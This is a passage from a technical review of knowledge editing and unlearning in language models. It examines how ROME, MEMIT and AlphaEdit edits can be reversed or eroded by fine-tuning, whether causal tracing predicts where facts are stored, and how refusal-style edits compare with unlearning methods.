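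The paper calls this over-attention. It argues that the edit writes such a strong signal for "Rome" that later attention layers pick it up rather than anything pointing to "Paris". The later MLP layers still behaved much as before. Applying the mask removed the late attention spikes in both models. MEMIT edits produced similar spikes, although each edited layer contributed a smaller change.

Part of this amplification follows from ROME's objective, which raised the new answer's average probability in GPT-2 XL to 0.87. Any answer with such a high probability needs a strong contribution from some of the model's layers. A fairer comparison would use facts whose answers already had a probability near 0.87 in the unedited model.

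The measure also doesn't show whether a head attends more to the subject. A head could attend to it exactly as much as before and still add more to the new answer because the vector it copies has become larger. Telling the two apart would require measuring the attention weights separately. Late attention doesn't always favour the new answer either, since Xie and colleagues found late heads that favoured the original one when the prompt mentioned it.

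The LLaMA-3.2 probabilities need checking. The paper reports an average probability of about 0.0002 for the edited answers, which would mean that the edited model almost never produced them. The researchers may have scored a different token from the one that begins the model's answer. If so, the first column of results for this model is also doubtful, but the comparison of top tokens is not affected.

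In a final experiment, the researchers kept the mask active while ROME made its edits. Editing success fell from 98% to 38%, with similar drops across relations. They take this as proof that edits need the masked weights. But more than a third of edits still worked without them, and they report no run with a different mask of the same size. ROME also computes its update from a fixed formula and cannot search for other weights that would work. A method that could adapt to the missing weights might do better than 38%.

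### Removing the largest components

Training the mask requires thousands of edits whose original answers are known. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a reversal method that needs no training, no copy of the original weights and no information about the edit. Paul Youssef and Christin Seifert worked on both papers, so they are not from independent groups.

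The method uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices in order of size:

Ŵ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component responds to one direction in the input (v) and adds one direction to the output (u), with strength σ. Youssef and colleagues expected a ROME update to dominate the first few components, because the update has to make the new answer very prominent. They removed the k largest components and left the rest of the matrix unchanged.

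The test used 310 CounterFact edits, each applied to a fresh model, with k up to 15. The table shows how often the model's next token matched the unedited model's, and how often the model still gave the new answer at the best setting.

| Model | Match with one component removed (%) | Best match (%) | Components removed at best | New answer remains (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1 | 94.5 | 11 | 1.3 |
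| GPT-J | 32.3 | 80.0 | 14 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 5.5 | 80.0 | 15 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 31.9 | 62.9 | 10 | 27.4 |

Without any removal, the match was below 1% on every model. The whole distribution of next-token probabilities also moved back towards the original, almost completely in GPT-2 XL and least in Qwen2.5. On six language benchmarks, Llama 3 models with their edits reversed did as well as those still edited.

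A match does not always mean that a fact has returned. For the prompt "The Evaporators was created in the country of", both the unedited and the reversed GPT-2 XL continued with "the same name, and". This counts as a successful reversal, even though neither model named a country. In another case, the unedited Llama 3 gave Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, while the reversed model put him in the United States. The rates therefore measure how far the model's behaviour returns to normal, which is not exactly the share of facts recovered.

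Other editing methods gave mixed results. For single MEMIT edits, the best rate was 55% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Mistral. For MEND, removing one component from each edited matrix gave 74% on GPT-2 XL and 71% on GPT-J. AlphaEdit was much harder to undo. The best rates were 81% on GPT-2 XL and 64% on Llama 3, but reaching them required removing 475 and 2,162 components, respectively, from each edited matrix.

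AlphaEdit's new answers also leave a weaker trace in the weights. Youssef and colleagues trained models to predict the new answer from the edited matrices alone. The predictions were correct in 91 to 99% of cases after ROME edits, depending on the model, but in under 3% after AlphaEdit edits. The strong signal behind the over-attention account may therefore be specific to ROME and similar methods. *One Mask to Rule Them All* did not test AlphaEdit.

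### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Removing the largest components undoes every edit in the matrix, including useful ones. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to undo only chosen edits. They used the edited model and a list of the subjects and relations to restore, but not the original answers or the original model.

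Their method puts an adjustable gate, a number between 0 and 1, on every entry of the largest singular vectors. Training sets the gates so that the model's predictions on the chosen facts resemble those of a reference model with all of these components removed. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one. For MEMIT, the method treats the edited layers one at a time, starting from the highest.

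In the main test, the researchers edited 100 facts, then reversed 50 of the edits and tried to keep the other 50. The table gives CounterFact results as percentages. For the reversed edits, it shows how often the next token matched the unedited model's, before and after reversal. For the edits they tried to keep, it shows how often the next token matched the edited model's.

| Editing method | GPT-2 XL: reversed facts | GPT-2 XL: kept facts | Llama 3: reversed facts | Llama 3: kept facts |
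|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21 → 96 | 74 | 28 → 76 | 84 |
| MEMIT | 47 → 82 | 84 | 21 → 59 | 55 |
| AlphaEdit | 33 → 84 | 84 | 26 → 50 | 57 |

Before any reversal, GPT-2 XL edited with MEMIT already agreed with the unedited model on 47% of the facts to be reversed, so reversal accounts for only part of the 82%. On Llama 3, reversing half of the MEMIT or AlphaEdit edits also disturbed more than 40% of the edits the researchers wanted to keep.

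Jiang and colleagues compared their method with using AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts again, with the reference model's predictions as the target. On CounterFact, re-editing preserved more of the other edits. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, for instance, it scored 85% on both sets of facts. On zsRE, the gates usually preserved more of the other edits.

These results show that separate edits occupy partly separate places in a matrix, at least when there are only a hundred of them. They add little independent evidence that the original facts survived, because the training target comes from the same removal of large components that Youssef and colleagues had already tested. But they also reveal a more precise attack on edits meant to hide something. An outsider who knew which subject had been edited could restore that fact and leave the rest of the model nearly unchanged.

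### Does reversal show that the fact was only suppressed?

ROME adds a rank-one matrix to the weight matrix W. Subtracting that matrix would restore the original model exactly, even if the edit had stopped the model from using the old fact at all. A successful reversal therefore shows that the edited weights still hold enough information to produce the original answer after another change, but not that the edited model was using the old fact.

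Removing the largest component comes close to this subtraction. Write the update as s · qpᵀ, where q is the direction that it adds to the output, p is the input direction that triggers it, and s is its size. If s is large compared with the rest of the matrix, then removing the largest component leaves approximately

(I − qqᵀ) W (I − ppᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. In GPT-2 XL, this is the old matrix without one of its 6,400 input directions and one of its 1,600 output directions. It would be surprising if such a matrix did not restore many of the old outputs.

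The measurements fit this explanation, because reversal worked best where removing a component was closest to subtracting the update. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed almost the same way as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and removing it restored 87% of outputs. In Llama 3, the similarity was only 0.20, and removing one component restored 5.5%.

Some of the recovery is still informative, because p is the direction the edit uses to identify its subject. In the toy layer from earlier, the key of the edited prompt lies entirely along p. With the stronger edit (v\* = 5n), removing the largest component makes the layer return zero for that prompt and 0.72u for the rephrased one. This removes "Rome", but "Paris" can return for the edited prompt only through some other part of the model. Keys in real layers also contain other directions, which the old matrix still responds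 to. If the original output returns, either those directions or other layers must be able to produce it without p.

Another weakness of the mask study is that its training facts and main test facts came from the same ten relations. The 1,700 test facts also shared only 204 original answers, so a mask might do well partly by favouring answers that are common for these relations. To check this, the researchers applied the ROME masks, without retraining them, to 1,000 edits from ten other relations. On GPT-2 XL, the original answer ranked above the new one in 77% of cases, only five points below the main test, so training on the same relations explains little of that model's result. On LLaMA-3.2, the rate fell from 79% to 59%. If a mask only removed the new answer and left the model choosing at random between the two, the original would rank higher about half the time, so 59% is much weaker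 evidence that facts came back.

MEMIT's results are harder to explain as the mask simply removing the edit. MEMIT changed five layers of GPT-2 XL, and the mask zeroed weights only in the last one, amounting to less than 1% of all the edited weights. The other four layers kept their changes, but the original answer still overtook the new one for 74% of unseen facts. Even for ROME, only 18% of the weights the mask removed in GPT-2 XL were ones that ROME had changed a lot. Targeting the largest changes directly took more pruning. Zeroing the 30% of weights that had changed most reversed over 90% of edits. The paper doesn't compare either approach with zeroing random weights, so it is hard to tell how much the results depend on which weights are zeroed.

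The objection doesn't apply to the AlphaEdit reversals either, but for a different reason. The edited matrices in Llama 3 have at most 4,096 components, so removing 2,162 of them to undo the edit also removes much of the original matrix. The model still gave its original next token 64% of the time. Those outputs could not have depended much on the removed components, though many of them may have been ordinary words rather than facts.

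The best evidence that an edited model still uses the old fact comes from tests that don't change its weights further. GPT-J, for example, gave the original answer to multi-step questions almost as often after PMET edited the last fact in the chain as it had before. For a deleted address, though, it matters little whether the fact was overwritten or suppressed, because an easy reversal of the edit reveals the address either way.

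### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model for a particular task, which changes the weights without targeting any edited fact. If an edit only suppresses the original fact, one might expect the original answer to reappear when fine-tuning destroys the edit.

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared 50 edited facts in GPT-2 XL with 100 unedited facts the model had learned in pretraining. They edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, or MALMEN, which works similarly to MEND. They then fine-tuned it on web text, other CounterFact facts, film review classification, or instruction following, leaving out any training text related to the edits.

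About 80% of the unedited facts survived. The other 20% had already been lost during editing, and fine-tuning on any of the four tasks hardly changed the rate. Edited facts generally survived less often, even though every edit had worked at first. ROME and MEMIT edits survived least often after fine-tuning on three of the tasks. After fine-tuning on the fourth, CounterFact facts, ROME edits survived most often, perhaps because the training sentences had the same form as the edits.

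In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026, first released in 2025), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues ran a much larger comparison with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND. The table shows the success rate (%) of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning tasks. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, changes all the original weights.

| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
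|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

The effect depends on the model. (For MEMIT on Llama 2, the paper prints the same row of figures for two datasets, so at least one is probably a mistake.) Larger batches of edits usually lost more. For example, after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to GPT-J, LoRA undid 25% of those that had worked. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes in directions that existing knowledge does not use, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without increasing the loss.

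The two studies disagree about whether freezing the layers near an edit protects it during fine-tuning. When Wen and Zhang fine-tuned only the layers of GPT-2 XL after layer 40, edited facts survived as well as unedited ones. Fine-tuning five layers around the edit damaged edited facts the most, which suggests that freezing those layers could protect them. Cheng and colleagues found that freezing the edited layers did not help. After 1,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, the success rate fell from 100% to 60% when they fine-tuned only the unedited layers, to 58% when they fine-tuned only the edited layers, and to 91% when they fine-tuned every layer. They attribute these figures to Llama 2, although some of the figures match their results for GPT-2 XL.

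Cheng and colleagues also report that when fine-tuning removes an edit, the model often gives a more common answer of the same kind instead of the original. In their clearest example, the edit changed Laurent Cars's place of employment from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered "London". If the edit had only suppressed "Paris", removing the edit should have restored "Paris".

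This is a problem for the idea of simple suppression, but the evidence is thin. The researchers examined examples by hand and did not count how often each outcome occurred. Of the three erased edits they print, one returned to the original answer, India. In the third, the model was asked which family Ramalinaceae belongs to and replied "Ramalinaceae", which repeats the name in the question instead of giving a more common alternative.

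Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the models' internal vectors much further than editing had, and in a nearly unrelated direction. Fine-tuning therefore did more than remove the edit, and could have weakened the original fact too. This is less likely to be the full explanation, because Wen and Zhang found that fine-tuning left most unedited facts intact. The edit itself may have damaged the original fact, or fine-tuning may have left enough of the edit to suppress "Paris" but not enough to produce "Philadelphia".

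The success rates on CounterFact give a rough measure of how often a model prefers the original answer, because an edit succeeds only if the new answer is more probable than the original. After 100 AlphaEdit edits followed by full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer in 19% of cases, close to the 22% for the unedited model. (The paper gives 21.92% for both 1,000 and 10,000 edits, which may be a copying error.) After the same treatment, Llama 2 preferred the new answer in 48% of cases, roughly what one would expect if fine-tuning had removed the edit and the model no longer favoured either answer.

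## What do the failures show about where facts are stored?

Causal tracing points to the middle MLP layers as the place where a model stores facts, and editing those layers changes the model's answer. However, the original answer often comes back, which should not happen if the fact was stored only in those layers and the edit fully rewrote it. Successful edits are therefore weaker evidence of where facts are stored than researchers have often assumed. Edits may rewrite only part of what those layers hold, or other parts of the model may also supply the fact. It is also possible that a fact has no single place in the weights.

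### What causal tracing measures

Causal tracing restores vectors, which exist only while a model processes a prompt, and does not change the weights. The vector at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added at that position, including what attention brought in from other tokens. If restoring it brings back "Seattle", the information is present by layer 15, but it could have come from the weights of any layer up to that point. Restoring only MLP outputs narrows the possible sources, though an MLP layer's output also depends on the vector it receives.

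Hase and colleagues (2023) show that the number of layers restored at once also shifts the apparent location of a fact. With a window of ten layers in GPT-J, the width Meng and colleagues used, the result labelled layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while the result labelled layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Restoring more layers favours layer 5. Smaller windows move many of the peaks towards layer 1.

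*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case in a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks, at layers 0 to 8 and 18 to 25, as if the model retrieved each fact twice. But when the experimenters disabled one layer at a time, no MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03. The later peak was the sum of many small contributions. The early layers mattered as a group. MLP layers 1 to 8 scored 0.781 on the paper's recovery measure by themselves, and 0.943 together with the attention in layer 0. This kind of tracing can identify a region that matters for recall, but not a particular matrix that holds the fact.

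### Does editing work best where tracing points?

Hase and colleagues tested how tracing results relate to editing success for individual facts. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one by restoring MLP outputs five layers at a time. They scaled the tracing effect so that 0 meant no recovery of the correct answer's probability and 1 meant full recovery. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) in separate edits, and calculated the rewrite score for each edit.

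Tracing was a poor guide to which layer to edit. At layer 6, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse for facts with stronger traces there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

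These figures should be read with care because nearly all the edits worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. The prediction errors in the study's appendix imply that the average there was close to zero. Almost all of the 94.7% therefore comes from the difference between layer 28 and the other layers, which left little variation for tracing to predict. Scores on paraphrased prompts are a fairer test of tracing. The choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variance, but tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points.

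The uniformly high scores are a problem for the original argument, which takes a successful edit at layer 6 to show that layer 6 held the fact. By the same reasoning, layer 25 held it too, because edits there also succeed. ROME searches for an output that makes the model give the new answer, and it can evidently find one at almost any layer of GPT-J.

Hase and colleagues tested whether their results arose because facts are spread so widely that every edit hits part of each one. They repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and tracing added 0.2 points. Results were similar with zsRE, with GPT-2 XL, and with a different localisation method that sets MLP outputs to zero.

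### Does tracing help with erasing a fact?

Inserting a false answer might depend little on where the original answer is stored, since the edit only has to outweigh it. Erasing a fact seems more likely to depend on its location, so Hase and colleagues repeated the comparison with the fact-erasure objective. They used the 489 facts whose original answer had a probability of at least 0.02, to ensure there was something to erase.

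They also tried "fact forcing", an objective designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. The edit has to make the model give the right answer even though noise covers the subject's name. The table gives the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that the regressions explained.

| Objective | Editing method | Layer alone | Layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | ROME | 94.7 | 94.8 |
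| Replacement | MEMIT, five layers | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Fact erasure | ROME | 85.7 | 85.8 |
| Fact erasure | MEMIT, five layers | 92.5 | 92.5 |
| Fact erasure | Fine-tuning, one layer | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Fact forcing | Fine-tuning, five layers | 63.4 | 66.6 |

The link was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, but even there tracing added only 3.2 points. For erasure, it never added more than 0.3 points. A developer who wants to lower the probability of "Paris" would therefore gain almost nothing by first tracing the fact about the Louvre.

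This result is better evidence about suppressing a fact than about erasing it from the weights, because the rewrite score measures only the original answer's probability at the end of the model. An edit that removed the fact from the weights would get the same score as one that cancelled it a few layers later. Editing the layers that tracing identifies might still leave less of the fact for the logit lens or a rephrased question to recover than editing other layers would. Testing this would require erasing the same facts at several layers and running extraction tests on each edited model.

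Hase and colleagues propose that many layers could store a fact, and that in practice some of them do. An edit to one layer can then override information that the model builds up in five or ten others, earlier or later. This would explain why the original answer survives, because the edit does not change the weights of the layers it overrides. They note, however, that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it. Later layers must therefore depend on receiving particular information at particular stages, which makes it surprising that a fact can enter at almost any layer.

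### What defenders of localisation can say

Tracing did usefully show that the subject's last token matters, and ROME works better on average when it edits there than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues grant this but note that a separate comparison for each fact would be stronger evidence than an average.

They also defend tracing by separating the question of which vectors carry a fact while the model answers from the question of which weights a developer should change to alter the answer. Tracing addresses only the first, so its poor record at predicting edits doesn't make its findings false. I see no good objection to this defence of tracing, but it weakens the argument for the storage claim. If the two questions are separate, a successful edit cannot confirm what tracing found, and that confirmation was half of the original argument.

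Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept these findings about tracing but reject the suggestion that understanding how a model works may not help anyone change its behaviour. They think the problem comes from looking only at MLP layers.

### How much do the MLP layers hold?

The view that MLP layers store facts is still common. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes probing and editing studies as strong evidence for it. Some of the evidence doesn't depend on editing. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* reports an experiment on GPT-2 XL that set the MLP or attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token, then measured what share of the top words in the subject's vector were related to the subject. Removing early MLP outputs cut this share by about 88%,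 while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed a bolder version, the knowledge-neuron thesis that two to five MLP neurons hold a given fact. Their method uses gradients to score how much each neuron contributes to the answer. Niu and colleagues applied it to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. The method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely, along with "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but more often accompanies a plural one.

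Yet changing these neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between singular and plural. In an earlier evaluation that Niu and colleagues cite, editing neurons to change facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons influence the answer, but the rest of the network usually determines it.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge. They also point out that ROME edits don't carry over to equivalent statements. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with "Ottawa". This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge". A pattern that leads from "the capital of Canada" to "Ottawa" is less than what a person knows, but it is enough to reveal a deleted answer, and it may well be stored in MLP weights.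 The grammar neurons don't rule this out, because the same layers could store both facts and grammar.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides more recent evidence for localisation. It reports candidate "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one particular person or thing, in the early layers of seven models, but the causal evidence was clear only in Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters). Even a neuron that responded only to the Louvre would show where the model recognises the Louvre, which is closer to ROME's key than to its value, and the museum's location could still come from other weights.

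Where facts are stored may also depend on the model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that in GPT and LLaMA models, blocking early MLP layers harmed recall the most, while in Qwen models, blocking early attention layers also caused a large drop. The paper infers that Qwen models store many facts in early attention. But the drop could occur even if early attention stored no facts. If "Louvre" enters the model as "Lou" and "vre", attention has to combine the two before an MLP layer can recognise the museum, so blocking attention would still harm recall.

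### Recall as a process

Another view is that a fact has no single location, because the model produces the answer through several components working in turn. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* gives the most detailed evidence for this. In GPT-2 XL, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's output for 68.2% of queries, and in at least one MLP layer's output for 31.3%.

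The attention layers made the answer prominent. Just before this step, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the logit lens read from the subject's vector, and attention moved it to first place.

Some attention heads also seem to hold facts themselves. The researchers multiplied each head's weight matrices by the model's token vectors to list the words that head promotes when it reads a given token. In cases where attention had extracted the answer, at least one head had the answer among its top ten words for one of the subject's tokens 30.2% of the time in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. The links in GPT-2 XL were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the network. This calculation is approximate because heads in a running model read vectors that earlier layers have already changed. Also, a head that links "Madrid" to "Spain" may have learned only an association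 between the two words, and nothing about a university in Madrid.

ROME and MEMIT do not change these attention heads. A head that promotes "Paris" whenever it attends to the Louvre's tokens can still do so after the edit, so the edit has to promote the new answer strongly enough to outweigh that effect.

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, took the opposite approach and searched for the weights a model needs to express particular facts. They trained masks that remove weights from GPT-2 models, aiming to stop the models from expressing a set of 11 to 40 facts, such as that a house is a building, while leaving other facts and ordinary language intact. On average the masks removed about 1.4% of the weights they covered, and perplexity on the chosen facts rose by between 253% and 5,589%, depending on the model.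 On facts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, it rose by 591 points. Removing the same number of weights at random raised it by only 24 points.

A small set of weights can be critical for expressing particular facts. But Bayazit and colleagues searched only the upper half of each model, because they expected the lower layers to handle basic features of language. In GPT-2 XL, this excluded the layers where tracing peaks and where ROME makes its edits, yet the search still found critical weights. The simplest way to reconcile this with the tracing result is that lower layers supply a fact and upper weights help read it out, so breaking either stage prevents the model from giving the answer.

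### Backup routes

If recall involves several components, a model might still recall a fact without some of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family with 1,209 CounterFact prompts. They replaced one layer's output at the last token with its output for a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the original answer.

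Later layers often made up for the damage. In one example, when the experimenters disabled attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more than usual. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, where these effects were strongest, they restored about 70% of the score that the answer would otherwise have lost. The researchers had trained the model without dropout, a technique that disables random parts of a network during training, so dropout could not have caused these effects.

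Because of this self-repair, a layer may be important even if the model still works without it. Self-repair could also help a deleted fact survive, but the experiment doesn't show this, because McGrath and colleagues swapped outputs temporarily and edited no weights. Fact erasure would be a better place to look for self-repair than a replacement edit, which also adds a strong signal for a new answer and so may not trigger the same response as a missing signal. And when a second attention layer compensates for the first, both may be reading the same subject vector, so the compensation doesn't necessarily mean that the model stores a second copy of the fact.

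Newer models show something similar in ordinary use. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2. The pattern was absent from GPT-2, which much editing research relies on. In models that have it, a layer may cancel an answer that was visible at the layer before, which is another reason to be careful with logit-lens readings.

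The most direct evidence that models can retrieve a fact by more than one route comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a subject for the model to answer correctly. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they kept Merkel's vectors in some layers and gave the other layers vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those other layers to process Merkel's name. They ran this test on two models, with 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each.

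| | Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | Qwen3 (8 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps in the main route | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer, main route | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative route | 13.9 | 18.1 |

For most facts, no single layer was enough, and four out of five facts had a second route that was longer and ran deeper into the model. An edit to an early layer could miss this second route. However, Hochman and colleagues count any route that differs at all from the main one as an alternative, so the two may share layers. They also acknowledge that a model may never use the deeper routes unless an experimenter forces it to. These routes could be remnants of training.

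They suggest their results explain why tracing doesn't predict where editing works. If recall needs several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, wherever the information comes from. This explanation fits edits to early layers better than edits to late ones. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, the subject's vector usually needed no further processing after layer 5 or 8, yet ROME could change GPT-J's answers by editing layer 25 of 28. GPT-J may work differently, but late edits more likely work by adding a strong new signal than by changing a step the old answer needed.

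### Where could a surviving answer come from?

When an edited model still produces "Paris", either the edit left some relevant information in the edited layer, or that layer was not the only source of the fact, or both. A second copy of the fact is one of several possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Possible source of "Paris" | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
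| An incomplete edit | "Paris" disappears if the edited layer's output for the Louvre is swapped for its output for an unrelated subject |
| A second store in other weights | "Paris" survives that swap, but disappears when the experimenter disables certain other layers |
| Related facts | "Paris" disappears once the model loses the linking facts, such as the location of the Tuileries |
| Copying from the prompt | A text that mentions Lyon makes the model answer "Lyon" |
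| A lucky guess | A model that never learned the fact gives "Paris" about as often |

Most of the failures fit more than one row. The rephrased prompts that recovered answers from GPT-J did not contain those answers, so the model could not have copied them from the prompt. But a rephrased prompt may receive only part of the edit, so the old value could have come from the same matrix that ROME changed, without a second copy stored elsewhere. Copying remains possible for the reversals that followed a passage about Toronto.

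Multi-step questions give better evidence that a fact is stored in a second place, because the original answers to them seemed to come from deeper MLP layers that the edit had not changed. But some of those answers may come from a direct association, such as one between Picasso and Madrid.

Self-repair makes the swap in the first two rows harder to interpret. If the model still answers "Paris" after the swap, later layers may have increased their contribution in response, and might have contributed little in an ordinary run. An experimenter would have to measure what those layers contribute in the edited model before disabling anything.

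Training small models on invented facts, as Takahashi and colleagues did to study popular subjects, would rule out several explanations. The experimenter could choose names that give no hint of the answer and leave out any facts that would let the model infer it. If the original answer still came back after an edit, on prompts that didn't contain it, the only remaining explanations would be an incomplete edit or a second store of the fact. Running Hochman and colleagues' search on the model before and after the edit could then help tell these apart by showing whether the surviving answer still passes through the edited layer.

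## Do unlearning or training-data filtering remove facts better than editing?

Locate-and-edit methods change only a few matrices, so their failures could come from changing too little of the model. Unlearning methods usually train many more of the weights, and a developer can also keep a fact out of the training data. If unlearned models also keep the facts they were trained to forget, then knowledge is hard to remove from a finished model by any method.

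*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) reviewed research up to the middle of 2026 and concluded that no family of methods it covered, including localised editing, achieves true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the material. A method could miss this very strict standard and still leave nothing an attacker could use, but editing and unlearning methods have also failed more practical tests. *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal et al., 2026) tested six localised editing and unlearning methods on five models and often recovered the original answers using only the released model. Ordinary fine-tuning suppressed the answers better, but its ripple effects were 5.2 times as large as those of editing.

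### Editing a model to refuse

The best case for editing comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*. They treat removal as an edit whose new answer is a refusal such as "I don't know", which resembles Patil and colleagues' empty-response objective. They compared five editing methods with four unlearning methods:

- Gradient ascent trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely.
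- Gradient difference does the same while also training the model on facts it should keep.
- KL minimisation adds a penalty to gradient ascent for changing the model's predictions on the facts to keep.
- The method labelled DPO trains the model to refuse the unwanted questions and to go on answering the others.

The editing methods were ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE and WISE. GRACE keeps its edits in a separate codebook. WISE writes them into a side memory, an extra copy of some weights that the model is supposed to use only for questions about edited facts.

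For knowledge from pretraining, Li and colleagues used 217 questions about real-world facts from TOFU. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. Before unlearning, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral scored 0.82 and 0.86. The table shows the scores after 40 facts were removed. A good method produces low scores on the facts to forget and high scores on the facts to keep.

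| Method | Llama 2: forget | Llama 2: keep | Mistral: forget | Mistral: keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| DPO | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| WISE | 0.28 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.66 |

Gradient ascent, KL minimisation and ROME ruined both Llama 2 and Mistral, and MEMIT ruined Llama 2. Li and colleagues combined the two scores by subtracting the score on the facts to forget from the other score and adding 1, so a perfect result is 2. AlphaEdit did best on Llama 2 with 1.61, while gradient difference scored 1.32. On Mistral, gradient difference scored 1.52, AlphaEdit 1.40 and WISE only 1.08. AlphaEdit was ahead again on the newer Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), but its score on the facts to forget was still 0.52.

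Li and colleagues also improved the results of ROME and MEMIT by joining five questions into each edit, which cut the number of edits from 80 to 16. They could do this because many questions can share one refusal. ROME then reached a combined score of 1.62 and MEMIT 1.63, compared with 1.64 for AlphaEdit and 1.60 for gradient difference.

Editing did worse on knowledge from fine-tuning. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on 400 questions and answers about invented sales and employment contracts from the PISTOL dataset. When they used AlphaEdit to remove 40 of these from Llama 2, the score on the other contract questions fell from 1.00 to 0.01. Gradient difference kept a score of 0.80 on the remaining contracts. After AlphaEdit, the model still scored 0.73 on real-world facts. These may have survived better than the contracts because AlphaEdit protects a sample of keys from Wikipedia,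 which would not cover invented contracts.

These tests measure the first sense of deletion and part of the second. When GPT-4 reworded the questions about real-world facts, AlphaEdit's score on Llama 2 rose only from 0.08 to 0.14, while WISE's rose from 0.28 to 0.46. Li and colleagues did not put other text before the questions, try to infer the answers from related facts, read the hidden layers, or try to restore the answers from the weights. They report a probability for the correct answers, but it is hard to interpret because it was 0.35 after both AlphaEdit and GRACE, even though GRACE had left most of the answers in place.

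A refusal is also weak evidence that a fact is gone from the weights, since Patil and colleagues could still extract many answers after empty-response edits. WISE cannot satisfy the fifth sense if the developer releases the model, because it leaves the original weights intact and anyone could run the model without the side memory.

### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Researchers can test whether facts remain in an unlearned model's weights by training the model on those facts again and measuring how quickly it relearns them. The result is hard to interpret without comparing it to a model that never learned the facts. Some defences are also designed to slow fine-tuning, so slow relearning doesn't show that the facts are gone.

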